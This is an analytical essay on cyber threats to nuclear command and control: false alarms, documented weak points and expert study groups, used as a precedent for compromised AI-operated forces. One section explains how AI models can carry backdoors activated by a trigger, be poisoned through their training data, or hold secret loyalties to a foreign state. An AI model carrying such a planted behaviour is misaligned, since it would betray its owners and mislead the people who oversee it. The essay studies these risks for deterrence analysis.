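# Cyber Attacks on Nuclear Command and Control as a Precedent for Compromised AI Forces

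## What a nuclear deterrent depends on, and what it means for one to be compromised

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, command posts, communication links and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. Since the 1980s, officials and scholars have worried that an adversary might secretly get into this system through its computers, and they have examined how that would affect deterrence in government documents, expert studies, theory and wargames. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence for sensing, planning and other work, and an adversary might tamper with those systems too. Few authors have treated this newer danger as a problem of deterrence, so the nuclear literature is the nearest precedent. How far it applies depends on what a deterrent consists of and which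 part of it an intruder can affect.

### Retaliation and the second strike

Deterrence by retaliation means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm in return. The defender must still be able to inflict that harm after being attacked, a condition that early American planning tended to neglect. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, pressed this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He objected to measuring deterrence by comparing numbers of bombers and rockets. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so even a large force might fail to deter if the enemy could catch it there. Deterrence depends on the ability to carry out a second strike, which is retaliation by the forces that survive an enemy's first attack.

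Attacks on the forces themselves are called counterforce. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* (2020), typical counterforce targets include missile silos, bomber and submarine bases, and command and control centres. An enemy who disables the command system does not need to find every missile. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, writes that stable deterrence relies on no state being able to carry out a successful first strike. A government that doubts its forces or their command system would survive one comes under use-or-lose pressure, meaning it has a reason to fire early because it may lose the ability to fire if it waits. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes this as the standard argument for why vulnerable command systems are dangerous, and then tests it.

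American planners express the chances of a single weapon as a product of probabilities. In the Department of Defense's notation,

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP and DE = PA × PD.

WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, which planners take from test data. PLS is the probability that the weapon survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is the probability that it gets through enemy defences. Their product is PA, the probability of arrival. Multiplying PA by PD, the probability that an arriving weapon does the required damage, gives the damage expectancy, DE. In an invented example, a missile is 90% reliable and has a 50% chance of surviving a first strike, a 90% chance of getting through defences and a 90% chance of destroying its target. Its damage expectancy is about 0.36, so a planner with a hundred such missiles, each aimed at a different target, could expect to destroy about 36 targets.

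None of these factors represents the chance that the launch order gets out, which would affect the result differently. If each missile independently has an even chance of surviving, roughly half of them survive. If the whole force depends on one order that has an even chance of getting through, the outcome is either all 36 targets or none. Real command systems have many redundant channels to avoid depending on a single order, but the possibility of stopping every missile at once would still make the command system a tempting target.

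### One warning, from satellite to launch order

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, divides the American system into four segments: warning sensors, command posts, communication links and the forces themselves. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the system has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, each a system in its own right. It grew piece by piece over decades, without a single overall design.

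An enemy's intercontinental missile can reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes. Satellites in high orbit detect the infrared signal of its engines within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars track it later as it coasts through space. Staff then combine the sensor data with intelligence reports and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the signals are valid. The American system looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of instrument is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. For North America, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, makes the final judgement on whether an attack is under way.

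That assessment goes by emergency conference call to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The main command post is in the Pentagon, and another is in Nebraska at the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. If an enemy destroys these fixed centres, E-4B and E-6B aircraft can take over.

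The president now has a few minutes to decide whether to launch. Winnefeld points out that two of the possible outcomes are disasters: the president doubts a real attack and does nothing, or responds to a false alarm by launching missiles that nobody can recall. If the president orders a launch, the order goes out as an emergency action message, a short authenticated instruction. It travels by land line, undersea cable, radio relay aircraft and satellite to missile silos, bombers and submarines, where crews check that it is genuine before acting on it. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) adds the task of keeping control of whatever forces survive, without which a government could start a nuclear war but not direct or end it.

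### Always and never

The system must always let operators carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and must never let a weapon launch or detonate without that order, whether by accident or through an unauthorised act. Officials call this the "always/never" requirement. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, credits his colleague Peter Feaver with the phrase "always/never dilemma" and calls the task impossible.

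It is a dilemma because each demand makes the other harder to meet. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that weapons kept ready to fire immediately are more likely to go off by mistake, while weapons with many locks and safeguards are more likely to be unavailable in a crisis. Deterrence still needs both demands met, because a threat to use weapons that may not work is not credible, and the opponent has little reason to stay behind a line if the weapons might go off anyway.

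One way to protect the "always" half is predelegation, which means giving lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. An enemy then gains less by killing the president or cutting communication lines. But predelegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, and the political scientist Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate early in a crisis.

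### What an intruder could do

A compromise is hidden access or planted behaviour that lets an adversary spy on, disable or misdirect a force. In principle, an intruder in a nuclear command system could spy on it, block it, feed it false information, or issue and alter orders.

Spying leaves the weapons working, but a defender who discovers it may still fear sabotage, even if the spy only wanted to confirm that the deterrent was sound. Lindsay notes that reconnaissance and sabotage use the same kind of access, so the defender cannot tell whether the software it has found also carries destructive code or could download it later.

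Blocking keeps warnings from reaching the command post or orders from reaching the forces. It breaks the "always" half of the requirement, much as bombing a command post would, but the victim may not know it has happened. The attacker has good reason to keep the intrusion secret, since a victim who discovers it can close it. This secrecy conflicts with deterrence, which relies on each side knowing what the other can do.

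Deception can break either half. False sensor data might suggest an attack that is not happening or conceal one that is, and so push a president towards one of Winnefeld's two disasters. Lindsay also considers a third party that deceives one nuclear power into believing another is about to strike, but he adds that this scenario also assumes somebody expects to gain from starting a nuclear war. An intruder who issued or altered orders would break the "never" half. This could happen on purpose or, as Lindsay stresses, by mistake, because attackers do not fully understand the systems they enter either.

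Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining remote, covert control over nuclear command "cannot be overstated". An attacker would need long reconnaissance, knowledge of the particular weapon system, rehearsals, and some idea of how the defenders would work around a failure. He thought only other nuclear powers were likely to try. He judged every route from a cyber operation to nuclear war very unlikely, but thought such operations still raise the risk somewhat.

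That was in 2019, and nuclear systems have been changing. Older American systems had little exposure to hackers because they were separate from the global internet. The Department of Defense expects cyber risks to grow as it moves nuclear systems to internet protocols. According to Schneider and colleagues, the modernisation that began in 2017 includes over 77 billion dollars of spending on digital replacements for older analogue equipment. Cortino and Murphy now count AI among the threats because an adversary could use it to corrupt orders or sensor data, or to harass parts of the system in ways that look like an attack by somebody else.

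### WarGames and the 1984 directive

The worry dates back to the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games accidentally hacks into American nuclear command and brings the superpowers to the brink of war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend of its release, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*, which draws on a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan. A few days later, on 8 June by MEL Magazine's account, he described the plot to a White House meeting and asked whether it could really happen. General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, returned a week later with an answer, which Kaplan quotes in *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016): "the problem is much worse than you think."

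On 17 September 1984 Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The directive warned that foreign states already made extensive use of the technology for breaking into electronic systems, and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It created a senior steering group and made the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, responsible for assessing how vulnerable government systems were.

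Schneider and colleagues treat the film as the start of a chain of events that led to the first major warning about cyber operations and nuclear stability. The directive supports a weaker claim, because its provisions concern the security of government computers and communications in general, and none singles out nuclear command. It also orders agencies to continue programmes begun under an earlier directive, PD-24, so official concern about intercepted communications predated the film. Lindsay writes more cautiously that the screening "allegedly" prompted Reagan to act.

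### When the force itself can be compromised

AI-operated forces are military forces in which AI systems do the sensing, planning, coordination or engagement that people used to do. One example would be a group of drones that find targets, divide them among themselves and attack without a pilot for each drone. Current AI models get their behaviour from training, in which developers adjust a very large set of numbers until the model performs well on many examples. Nobody writes the behaviour down as rules, so an inspector cannot find a hidden instruction simply by reading the program.

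An adversary could compromise an AI model through a backdoor, which has no close equivalent in a missile silo. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a drone's recognition software might identify armoured vehicles correctly in every test but classify any vehicle with a certain painted pattern as a civilian lorry. The pattern is the trigger, and a tester who does not know it is unlikely to find it by chance. Researchers have planted backdoors in AI models in the laboratory. One method is data poisoning, in which an adversary adds doctored examples to the model's training data. Someone with direct access to the training process could also plant the behaviour without touching outside data.

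A secret loyalty is broader. It is a planted disposition to serve someone other than the model's owner across many situations, without a single trigger. A planning system secretly loyal to a foreign state might usually give good advice, but subtly worse advice whenever that state's interests were at stake. A tester has no one pattern to search for, and each bad recommendation, taken alone, could pass for an honest error.

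In the nuclear case, doubt falls mainly on the links between leaders and weapons. Command and control, in Larsen's words, "provides the links between nuclear forces and presidential authority." A president may wonder whether a warning is true or whether an order will get through, but can reasonably expect a missile that receives a valid order to perform about as well as it did in tests. In an AI-operated force, doubt can fall on the force itself. The order may arrive intact and the force may still fail to carry it out, or carry it out in a way that suits the enemy. A government that distrusts one communication link can add another of a different type, but an extra link does not help if the government distrusts the model that receives the order, and there may be no crew there to notice that something is wrong. This contrast is an inference from how the two kinds of force work and does not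 come from the nuclear sources.

The distinction between compromising a force and compromising its command and control is also not sharp. Nuclear weapons contain software and have long supply chains, and Lindsay counts research, testing and procurement among the things a nuclear state must watch for tampering. He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in 2013 that he worried about a cyber attack "on the weapons systems themselves" as well as on command and control. An AI-operated force usually still needs links to its commanders, which an adversary can jam or imitate.

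## The documentary record: known failures, intrusions and plans against nuclear command

Nobody has publicly documented a successful cyber attack on a working nuclear command system. The public evidence concerns accidents, official reviews of weak points, and reports of what the United States and its allies have planned or done to other countries' weapons. This evidence varies in quality. Some incidents are documented in declassified letters and memoranda from the officers responsible, while some of the most alarming claims come from one author's interviews with unnamed officials.

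### The simulated attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Other warning systems reported no launches, and NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. These details come from the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

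Press reports at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, blamed a NORAD staff member for loading a training tape into the live system by mistake. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) repeats this account from a declassified official history, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, likewise describes test data entering the live computers by accident.

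The best evidence on the cause is a letter from NORAD's commander to the Air Force chief of staff. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980) wrote that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether human error, computer error or both had caused it. The documents establish that simulated data reached live displays, but not how it got there. They show more clearly that engineers were testing on the live system because NORAD had asked for a separate test computer and its superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million.

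The most famous detail is less well supported. Robert Gates, a later secretary of defense, wrote in a 1996 memoir that the alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. An aide told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call reported that other sensors showed nothing. Gates heard this from Brzezinski, so the account is secondhand and relies on one man's memory. It also conflicts with a 1979 *New York Times* report, in which officials said the warning had not been urgent enough to notify senior people.

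The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and sent Carter a message calling such errors a "tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had told the American leadership about it.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD's computers caused more false alarms seven months later, and this time investigators found a likely cause. To check that its lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages to three other command posts, at SAC, the Pentagon and a backup site in Maryland. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled them began replacing some of the zeros with the digit 2, at random. NORAD's staff could not see this because they had no display of what their equipment was sending.

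*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a timeline from declassified documents, which give conflicting times for some events. On 28 May the display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and the one in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference, and NORAD began a technical investigation. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental ones that had supposedly already landed.

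The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, a level of alarm that brings in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. SAC ended its alert about 33 minutes after the first false reading. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

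Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alerts at the request of the Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), staff at every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and command posts were seeing different things. The senators denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, saying that people had corrected the machines' errors.

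Others judged the incidents more harshly. GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The 2023 reconstruction asks why the alarm of 3 June went on so long. NORAD had told the other posts several times that no sensor had detected anything, but the Pentagon still raised the level of the conference. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way of closing the incident and making sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation the 2023 reconstruction considers far too generous.

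These judgements can be reconciled. Starting bomber engines is a reversible step meant to save the aircraft from destruction on the ground, and nobody came close to ordering a launch. Still, a chip worth less than a dollar raised the readiness of part of the nuclear force twice in four days. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that any warning, false or not, would force SAC to take such precautions.

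Even the cause is less certain than the story of the 46-cent chip suggests. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. According to the Senate report, the error did recur on 6 June, so perhaps only later attempts to reproduce it failed. A chip that inserts 2s also does not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May, or a display of six missiles at the Pentagon on 6 June.

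After the June 1980 false alarms, NORAD gave the line-checking messages their own format and installed a display of everything it sent out. SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This cross-check works only if staff can understand both sources. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* considers the same night with an AI system's assessment in place of a row of digits. A telephone call to NORAD might then settle nothing, because NORAD's own staff might not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

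### Fifty missiles out of contact in 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. This failure affected the links to the weapons, whereas the 1979 and 1980 failures had affected warning.

The squadron's five underground control centres take turns sending each missile electronic queries about its condition. One centre had apparently transmitted in the wrong time slot, according to a spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the result to fifty people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (Pessin, 2010) reported that the same type of part had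 failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Security teams spent several hours checking all 50 silos and found no sign of sabotage.

Everyone agrees that the 2010 ICBM outage happened, and the official statements date from the same week, but how much the outage mattered is disputed. *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports officials as saying that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that backup systems could have fired them if necessary. A spokesman said the squadron's wartime capability "was never significantly affected."

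The best-known critic is Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons scholar at Princeton who co-founded Global Zero, which opposes nuclear weapons. In *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), an op-ed reprinted by Asharq Al-Awsat, he wrote that the crews could not have fired the missiles on the president's orders or known whether an enemy was trying to launch them. Officials at first thought hackers might have got in, and the alarm reached the White House. John Noonan, a former launch crew member at the base, told a panel that the failure was "a big deal", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

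Blair and the Air Force were partly describing different things. Blair meant the crews underground, while the officials meant the whole system, including an airborne control centre that could have sent the launch order. That backup was not active that day because the country was not on high alert, so activating it would have taken some time. It also does not fully answer Blair's worry about monitoring, since the crews on duty could not monitor the missiles for those 45 minutes or tell from their own consoles whether the cause was a bad circuit board or an intruder.

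### Blair's account of the submarine transmitter

Blair made a more serious claim in the same op-ed, in a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why our nuclear weapons can be hacked* (2017). He wrote that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon found a hole in the computer defences of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to ballistic missile submarines in the Atlantic. He wrote that outside hackers could have taken control of the transmitter, and that the discovery so alarmed the Navy that it radically changed how submarine crews accept a launch order.

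Blair said he had learned of this in interviews with military officials. He did not claim that anyone had used the weakness. His account specifies the place, the period and the Navy's response, which makes it easier to confirm or refute, but outsiders have to take it on trust. If true, it matters because it concerns false orders, which are harder to produce than a blocked signal. Controlling a transmitter would not have been enough to make a submarine crew act on a false order, since crews first check that an order is genuine. But the Navy would have had little reason to change its procedures if it had thought those checks were sufficient.

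He also described a weakness in the Minuteman silos, whose internet connections could have let hackers shut down the missiles' guidance systems. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. Other writers repeat such claims as established fact. Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues (2017), in *Project on Nuclear Issues*, list "documented vulnerabilities" in the land-based missile force, including false orders sent through a backup antenna and an attack on thousands of feet of buried cable. Their source is an earlier article by Blair, so the list is not independent confirmation. In *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, Blair called for a comprehensive examination of the threat and an agreement among rival states to keep cyber intrusions out of nuclear networks.

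### What official reviews found

American officials knew decades ago that their command system had weak points. A SAC task group reported in 1979 that the warning and communication systems were "fragile", and that an enemy could use jamming, sabotage or the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion to deny leaders the warning they needed. Two years later a senior Pentagon official released a broader study, which concluded that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive an attack and stay connected to the nuclear forces, especially if the attack came as a surprise. Gartzke and Lindsay quote both findings from the declassified official history. The findings are good evidence of what officials believed, but they mainly concern a nuclear war already under way, and the passages quoted do not mention computer intrusions.

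In its reviews from the same period, GAO found that NORAD's computers had been mismanaged. The warning system ran on 84 computers with over ten million software instructions. The system was about five years behind schedule, and an Air Force inspector put the extra cost at $80 million to $100 million. The auditors blamed divided management and an order from the Joint Chiefs to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. They attributed the false alarms to faulty procedures and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages.

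Software of that size is also hard to secure. Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of one error per thousand lines of code, which would imply roughly ten thousand errors in NORAD's system. Most errors don't let an intruder in, but the defender has to find the ones that do.

Later official statements explicitly mention cyber attack. In 2013, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on advanced cyber threats to military systems. Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues see its conclusions echoed in 2014 testimony to Congress by Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command. Haney said that the ageing command system still did its job but that the risk was increasing, and he listed today's "digital security environment" among the challenges. The unclassified summary of a 2015 audit, quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay, said only that "known capability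 gaps or deficiencies remain," which leaves unclear whether hackers could use any of them to get in.

### Plans and operations against other countries

The most detailed public description of a plan to disrupt nuclear command concerns CANOPY WING, an alleged secret American programme against the Soviet Union. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, supposedly from a source inside NATO. According to the list that Gartzke and Lindsay reproduce, the programme included:

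- microscopic carbon fibres and chemical weapons to short-circuit communications and weapons systems;
- electronic jamming just before an attack, to make a counterattack impossible;
- precision weapons to destroy command bunkers;
- computer-simulated voices to replace genuine orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines;
- transmitters belonging to Radio Free Europe and other stations, to create interference.

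Little of this was hacking in the modern sense, though Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber operations could now do many of the same jobs more quietly. They also argue that such a plan would have made sense only if combined with a strike on Soviet forces. An opponent that loses only its communications will restore them, prepare to launch, and close the routes the attacker used, so the attacker gets only one chance.

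The evidence for CANOPY WING comes through a hostile intelligence service, and Gartzke and Lindsay call the details "sketchy". They find the programme credible because it fits with other American counterforce efforts of the period. By 2019 Lindsay was describing it without those reservations, as "a Cold War program". He quotes Warsaw Pact officials who said that it had sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines. Even if the documents exaggerated American capabilities, that reaction suggests that these officials took the threat to their command system seriously.

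Stuxnet, the computer code that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010, is much better established. Both papers attribute it to the United States, and Lindsay also names Israel. It shows that governments will secretly enter another country's sensitive nuclear facilities and damage them. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the attack did not involve a launch order or warning system. It also took years of cautious probing by much stronger states against a weaker one. Lindsay also mentions a case closer to the battlefield, in which Israel reportedly used cyber operations to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear facility.

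The North Korean case, if true, would come closest to an attack on a nuclear deterrent. Press reports in 2017 suggested that American sabotage had contributed to a run of North Korean missile failures. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" used cyber and electronic warfare to manipulate data inside North Korea's missile systems, reportedly to slow the country's weapons programme. New missiles often fail without sabotage, so the failures alone do not show whether it occurred, and the two governments that might know have strong reasons not to say. North Korean engineers may also have struggled to tell sabotage from bad design.

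### From an accident to an attack

Writers on this subject often cite the false alarms as examples of what a hacker could do. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that if a fault can happen by mistake, one has to assume that somebody could at least technically cause it on purpose. But they add that a deliberate attack would be far harder to carry out, and that NORAD detected its errors and recovered from them.

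The 1980 accounts give some idea of what an attacker would need beyond the random digits the chip produced. An intruder able to alter the same messages could have picked a believable number, made it grow as a real attack would, and sent it to every command post. That would have removed two of the three reasons the staff had for disbelieving their screens. The third would have remained, because the satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine missiles also sent their data directly to all four command posts. The intruder would have had to forge those signals too, in step with the false messages and probably without having rehearsed on the real system. Hart and Goldwater do not discuss such a case, but it follows from their description of how the data travelled.

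Causing confusion would have taken much less, since random digits kept an alert going on 3 June for longer than an intercontinental missile needs to reach the United States. The senators asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack "preceded by stray and erroneous data introduced into the system". They did not say who might introduce it, but the 2023 reconstruction takes them to mean what would now be called a cyber attack. If that is right, two senators raised the problem in an official report three years before *WarGames*.

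The lack of any publicly known attack is only weak evidence that none has happened. A successful intruder would keep the access secret, and a victim who discovered it would also have good reason to keep quiet. Hart and Goldwater learned that computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of even these ordinary faults before June 1980. In 2012 the National Security Archive was still trying to obtain NORAD's full report on the 1979 alarm, and Pentagon censors had removed most of one of Brown's memos to Carter.

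Nearly all of the documents are also American. Gartzke and Lindsay suspect that other countries' systems, especially those of newer nuclear powers such as North Korea, may be easier to enter, but almost nothing is public about how those systems fail. Some may also fail differently. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that allowed a few officers in a bunker to send launch orders to the missile force under certain conditions. The National Security Archive gives the example of losing contact with the country's leaders while nuclear weapons were exploding. An intruder who cut the links between leaders and weapons would make retaliation less likely in the American system, but would satisfy one of the conditions for launch in a system like Perimeter.

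## What the expert study groups concluded: Chatham House, NTI and others

Experts outside government have had no real attack on nuclear command to study, so they have started from known weaknesses and asked what an intruder could do with them. Three studies published between 2016 and 2018 did this in detail. They differed on how alarmed to be, but all concluded that a government's doubts about its own systems could do harm even if nobody had broken in.

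### Enabling and disabling attacks

In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Futter (2016) sorted attacks by what the attacker is trying to achieve. Futter, a political scientist, wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. He used public documents, press reports and interviews, some off the record, with officials and experts.

An enabling attack is meant to cause a launch or a nuclear explosion. The hacker might break into the launch controls, send false orders to the crews, or make the warning system show an attack that is not happening. A disabling attack is meant to stop the weapons from working. The hacker might sabotage them, cut the communications that carry orders, or steal information that reveals how to defeat the weapons.

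Disabling and enabling attacks threaten different halves of the always/never requirement and probably appeal to different attackers. A state planning to strike first would want to disable its enemy's missiles and would have little reason to set them off, since they might be aimed at its own cities. An enabling attack makes more sense for a terrorist group, or for a third country that wants two rivals to fight.

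Futter thought spying was by far the largest part of the problem, and that sabotage was a much smaller part but far more worrying. His list of cases begins in 1986, when the systems administrator Clifford Stoll discovered that a German hacker had broken into American military and research computers. The hacker was working for the KGB, which wanted information on nuclear weapons and missile defence.

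Futter also distinguished actual compromise, such as infected software or corrupted data, from the fear of it, which can come from worst-case thinking alone. He expected this fear to make commanders in a crisis trust their forces less and feel pressed to act sooner. He thought it could even lead to what he called mutually unassured destruction, in which states are no longer sure they could retaliate.

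Still, Futter is the least alarmed of these writers. He thought that hackers make the old problems of nuclear command more complicated but don't fundamentally change them, and that talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was probably overhyped. He pointed out that even Stuxnet did limited damage and killed nobody.

### Chatham House's thirteen points of attack

Unal and Lewis (2018), of the London international affairs institute Chatham House, were more worried in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. They drew on published material and a July 2017 meeting of nuclear, cyber and AI specialists. They began with a list of thirteen areas where an attacker might get in, which Chatham House researchers had first published in a 2017 volume from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

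Three of the thirteen areas are communication links, which run between command centres, from command stations to missiles and their launch platforms, and between allied command centres. Seven concern data: the readings that missiles send back, the centres that interpret intelligence, the targeting information that crews load before launch, live targeting data from satellites, live targeting data from ground stations, weather reports, and the positions of launch platforms such as submarines. The other three are computers used in transport, computers in laboratories and assembly plants, and autonomous robotic systems.

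Much of this list lies outside the chain that carries a launch order. An intruder who altered a missile's target coordinates would not need to interfere with the order, because the missile would launch on command and land in the wrong place. In planners' terms, the weapon would survive and arrive as expected but have little chance of destroying its target, and its owners might not find out until they used it.

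Unal and Lewis describe three methods of attack. Data manipulation alters the information that missile systems and their operators receive. Jamming, as they use the term, overloads or blocks a system so that messages cannot get through. Spoofing creates false information that seems to come from a legitimate source. Operators can notice jamming because communication stops, but manipulation and spoofing are harder to notice because the screens keep working normally.

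They apply this to the American rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm an attack. An intruder who compromised some of the main sites that handle warning data might not fool both kinds of sensor. But officers who learned of the intrusion would at least lose confidence in the cross-check, and they would have no equally good replacement.

Attackers could also get in through the supply chain. Private companies do much of the work on American and British nuclear weapons, and hackers attack those companies constantly. They broke into Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics in 2010 and mounted a significant attack on Lockheed Martin in 2011. Firms have reasons to keep quiet about such breaches, including their share price and the risk of lawsuits. Someone who tampered with a computer chip at the factory could make it fail, corrupt data, or leak data while appearing to work.

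Unal and Lewis use North Korea as their example. After a 2012 rocket test, investigators found from the debris that most of the parts had come from Britain, the United States and South Korea, and that UN sanctions did not cover them. Unal and Lewis think it is clear that someone could infiltrate the programme through its suppliers. The debris supports that, but it does not show that anyone did so.

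Unal and Lewis's most important claim is that a state in peacetime may not know whether an adversary has already planted something in its weapons, and that this uncertainty could affect its decisions about deterrence. A government that suspects sabotage may become more cautious or more desperate. Unal and Lewis also describe a nearly opposite danger. If one side has secretly disabled the other's weapons, the victim may still believe that they work, so both sides may be overconfident and take more risks. They do not say which danger is more likely.

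The study groups recommended giving leaders more time, involving more people in the decision, keeping analogue channels alongside digital ones, and setting up hotlines for cyber incidents. They wanted leaders, not their deputies, to practise making decisions with unreliable information. In 2018 they also warned that armed forces might hand decisions to AI systems that learn from experience, and that people tend to believe a machine's output without questioning it.

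Two months later, in *Cyber Armageddon*, Unal (2018) considered why no state had yet attacked. At least part of her answer is that an attack would be difficult. It would take extraordinary capabilities that only states have, and the attacker would need to get into closed networks, physically or remotely, by exploiting a range of weaknesses. But she also writes that an insider could plant malware that stayed dormant and unnoticed for months or years.

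### NTI's four scenarios

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, convened a study group in 2016. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, Sam Nunn, a former senator, and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, chaired it. The members included Admiral Winnefeld, Scott Sagan, Futter and a former head of US Strategic Command. They met twice, first to agree that the threat was real and then, in June 2017, to work through four scenarios. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer (2018) wrote up the results for NTI in *Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*. Taking part did not commit members to every conclusion.

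In the first scenario, tension with Russia is high and NORAD's screens show many incoming missiles in the middle of the night. Someone has corrupted the warning system, and nobody else knows. The president and his aides are unsure whether the attack is real because they know such spoofing is possible, but they have no time to check. If they wait and the attack is real, they may lose a large part of the nuclear force.

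Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer describe a scenario in which an intruder fakes a warning of nuclear attack. They answer "Could it happen?" with "Absolutely", citing the American false alarms of 1980 and a Soviet one in 1983, when a warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles. They think the most plausible culprit is a third party or a non-state group, since a hostile state would be more likely to hide a real attack than to fake one. The scenario does not explain how the intruder would also deceive the second, independent type of sensor, which is the hardest step.

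In the second scenario, Russian commanders receive an unlikely warning of incoming missiles during a political crisis. They try frantically to reach their American counterparts, but the lines are down. They know that hackers have been trying to get into their systems for months, but they do not know whether the warning is genuine or whether the same hackers cut the lines. In other versions, an adversary cuts the links between leaders and commanders, or between crews and weapons, and leaders doubt whether an order to retaliate would get through.

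Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer cite as evidence the loss of contact with fifty missiles in 2010 and two attacks on civilian systems. In 2015 hackers who attacked Ukraine's electricity grid also flooded the power company's phone lines, so customers could not report the blackout. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer shut down a safety display at a nuclear power station in Ohio for five hours.

In the third scenario, an adversary gets past a supplier's background checks and puts malicious code into parts for nuclear weapons or delivery systems. Nobody else knows until the adversary activates the code or the owner finds it. Discovery may be the more dangerous outcome, because leaders then have to guess what the adversary intended, whether the problem goes beyond the parts they have checked, and whether more attacks will follow. In the worst case, which Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer also consider the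 least likely, the adversary feels bold enough to strike or the United States feels pressure to use its weapons before it loses them.

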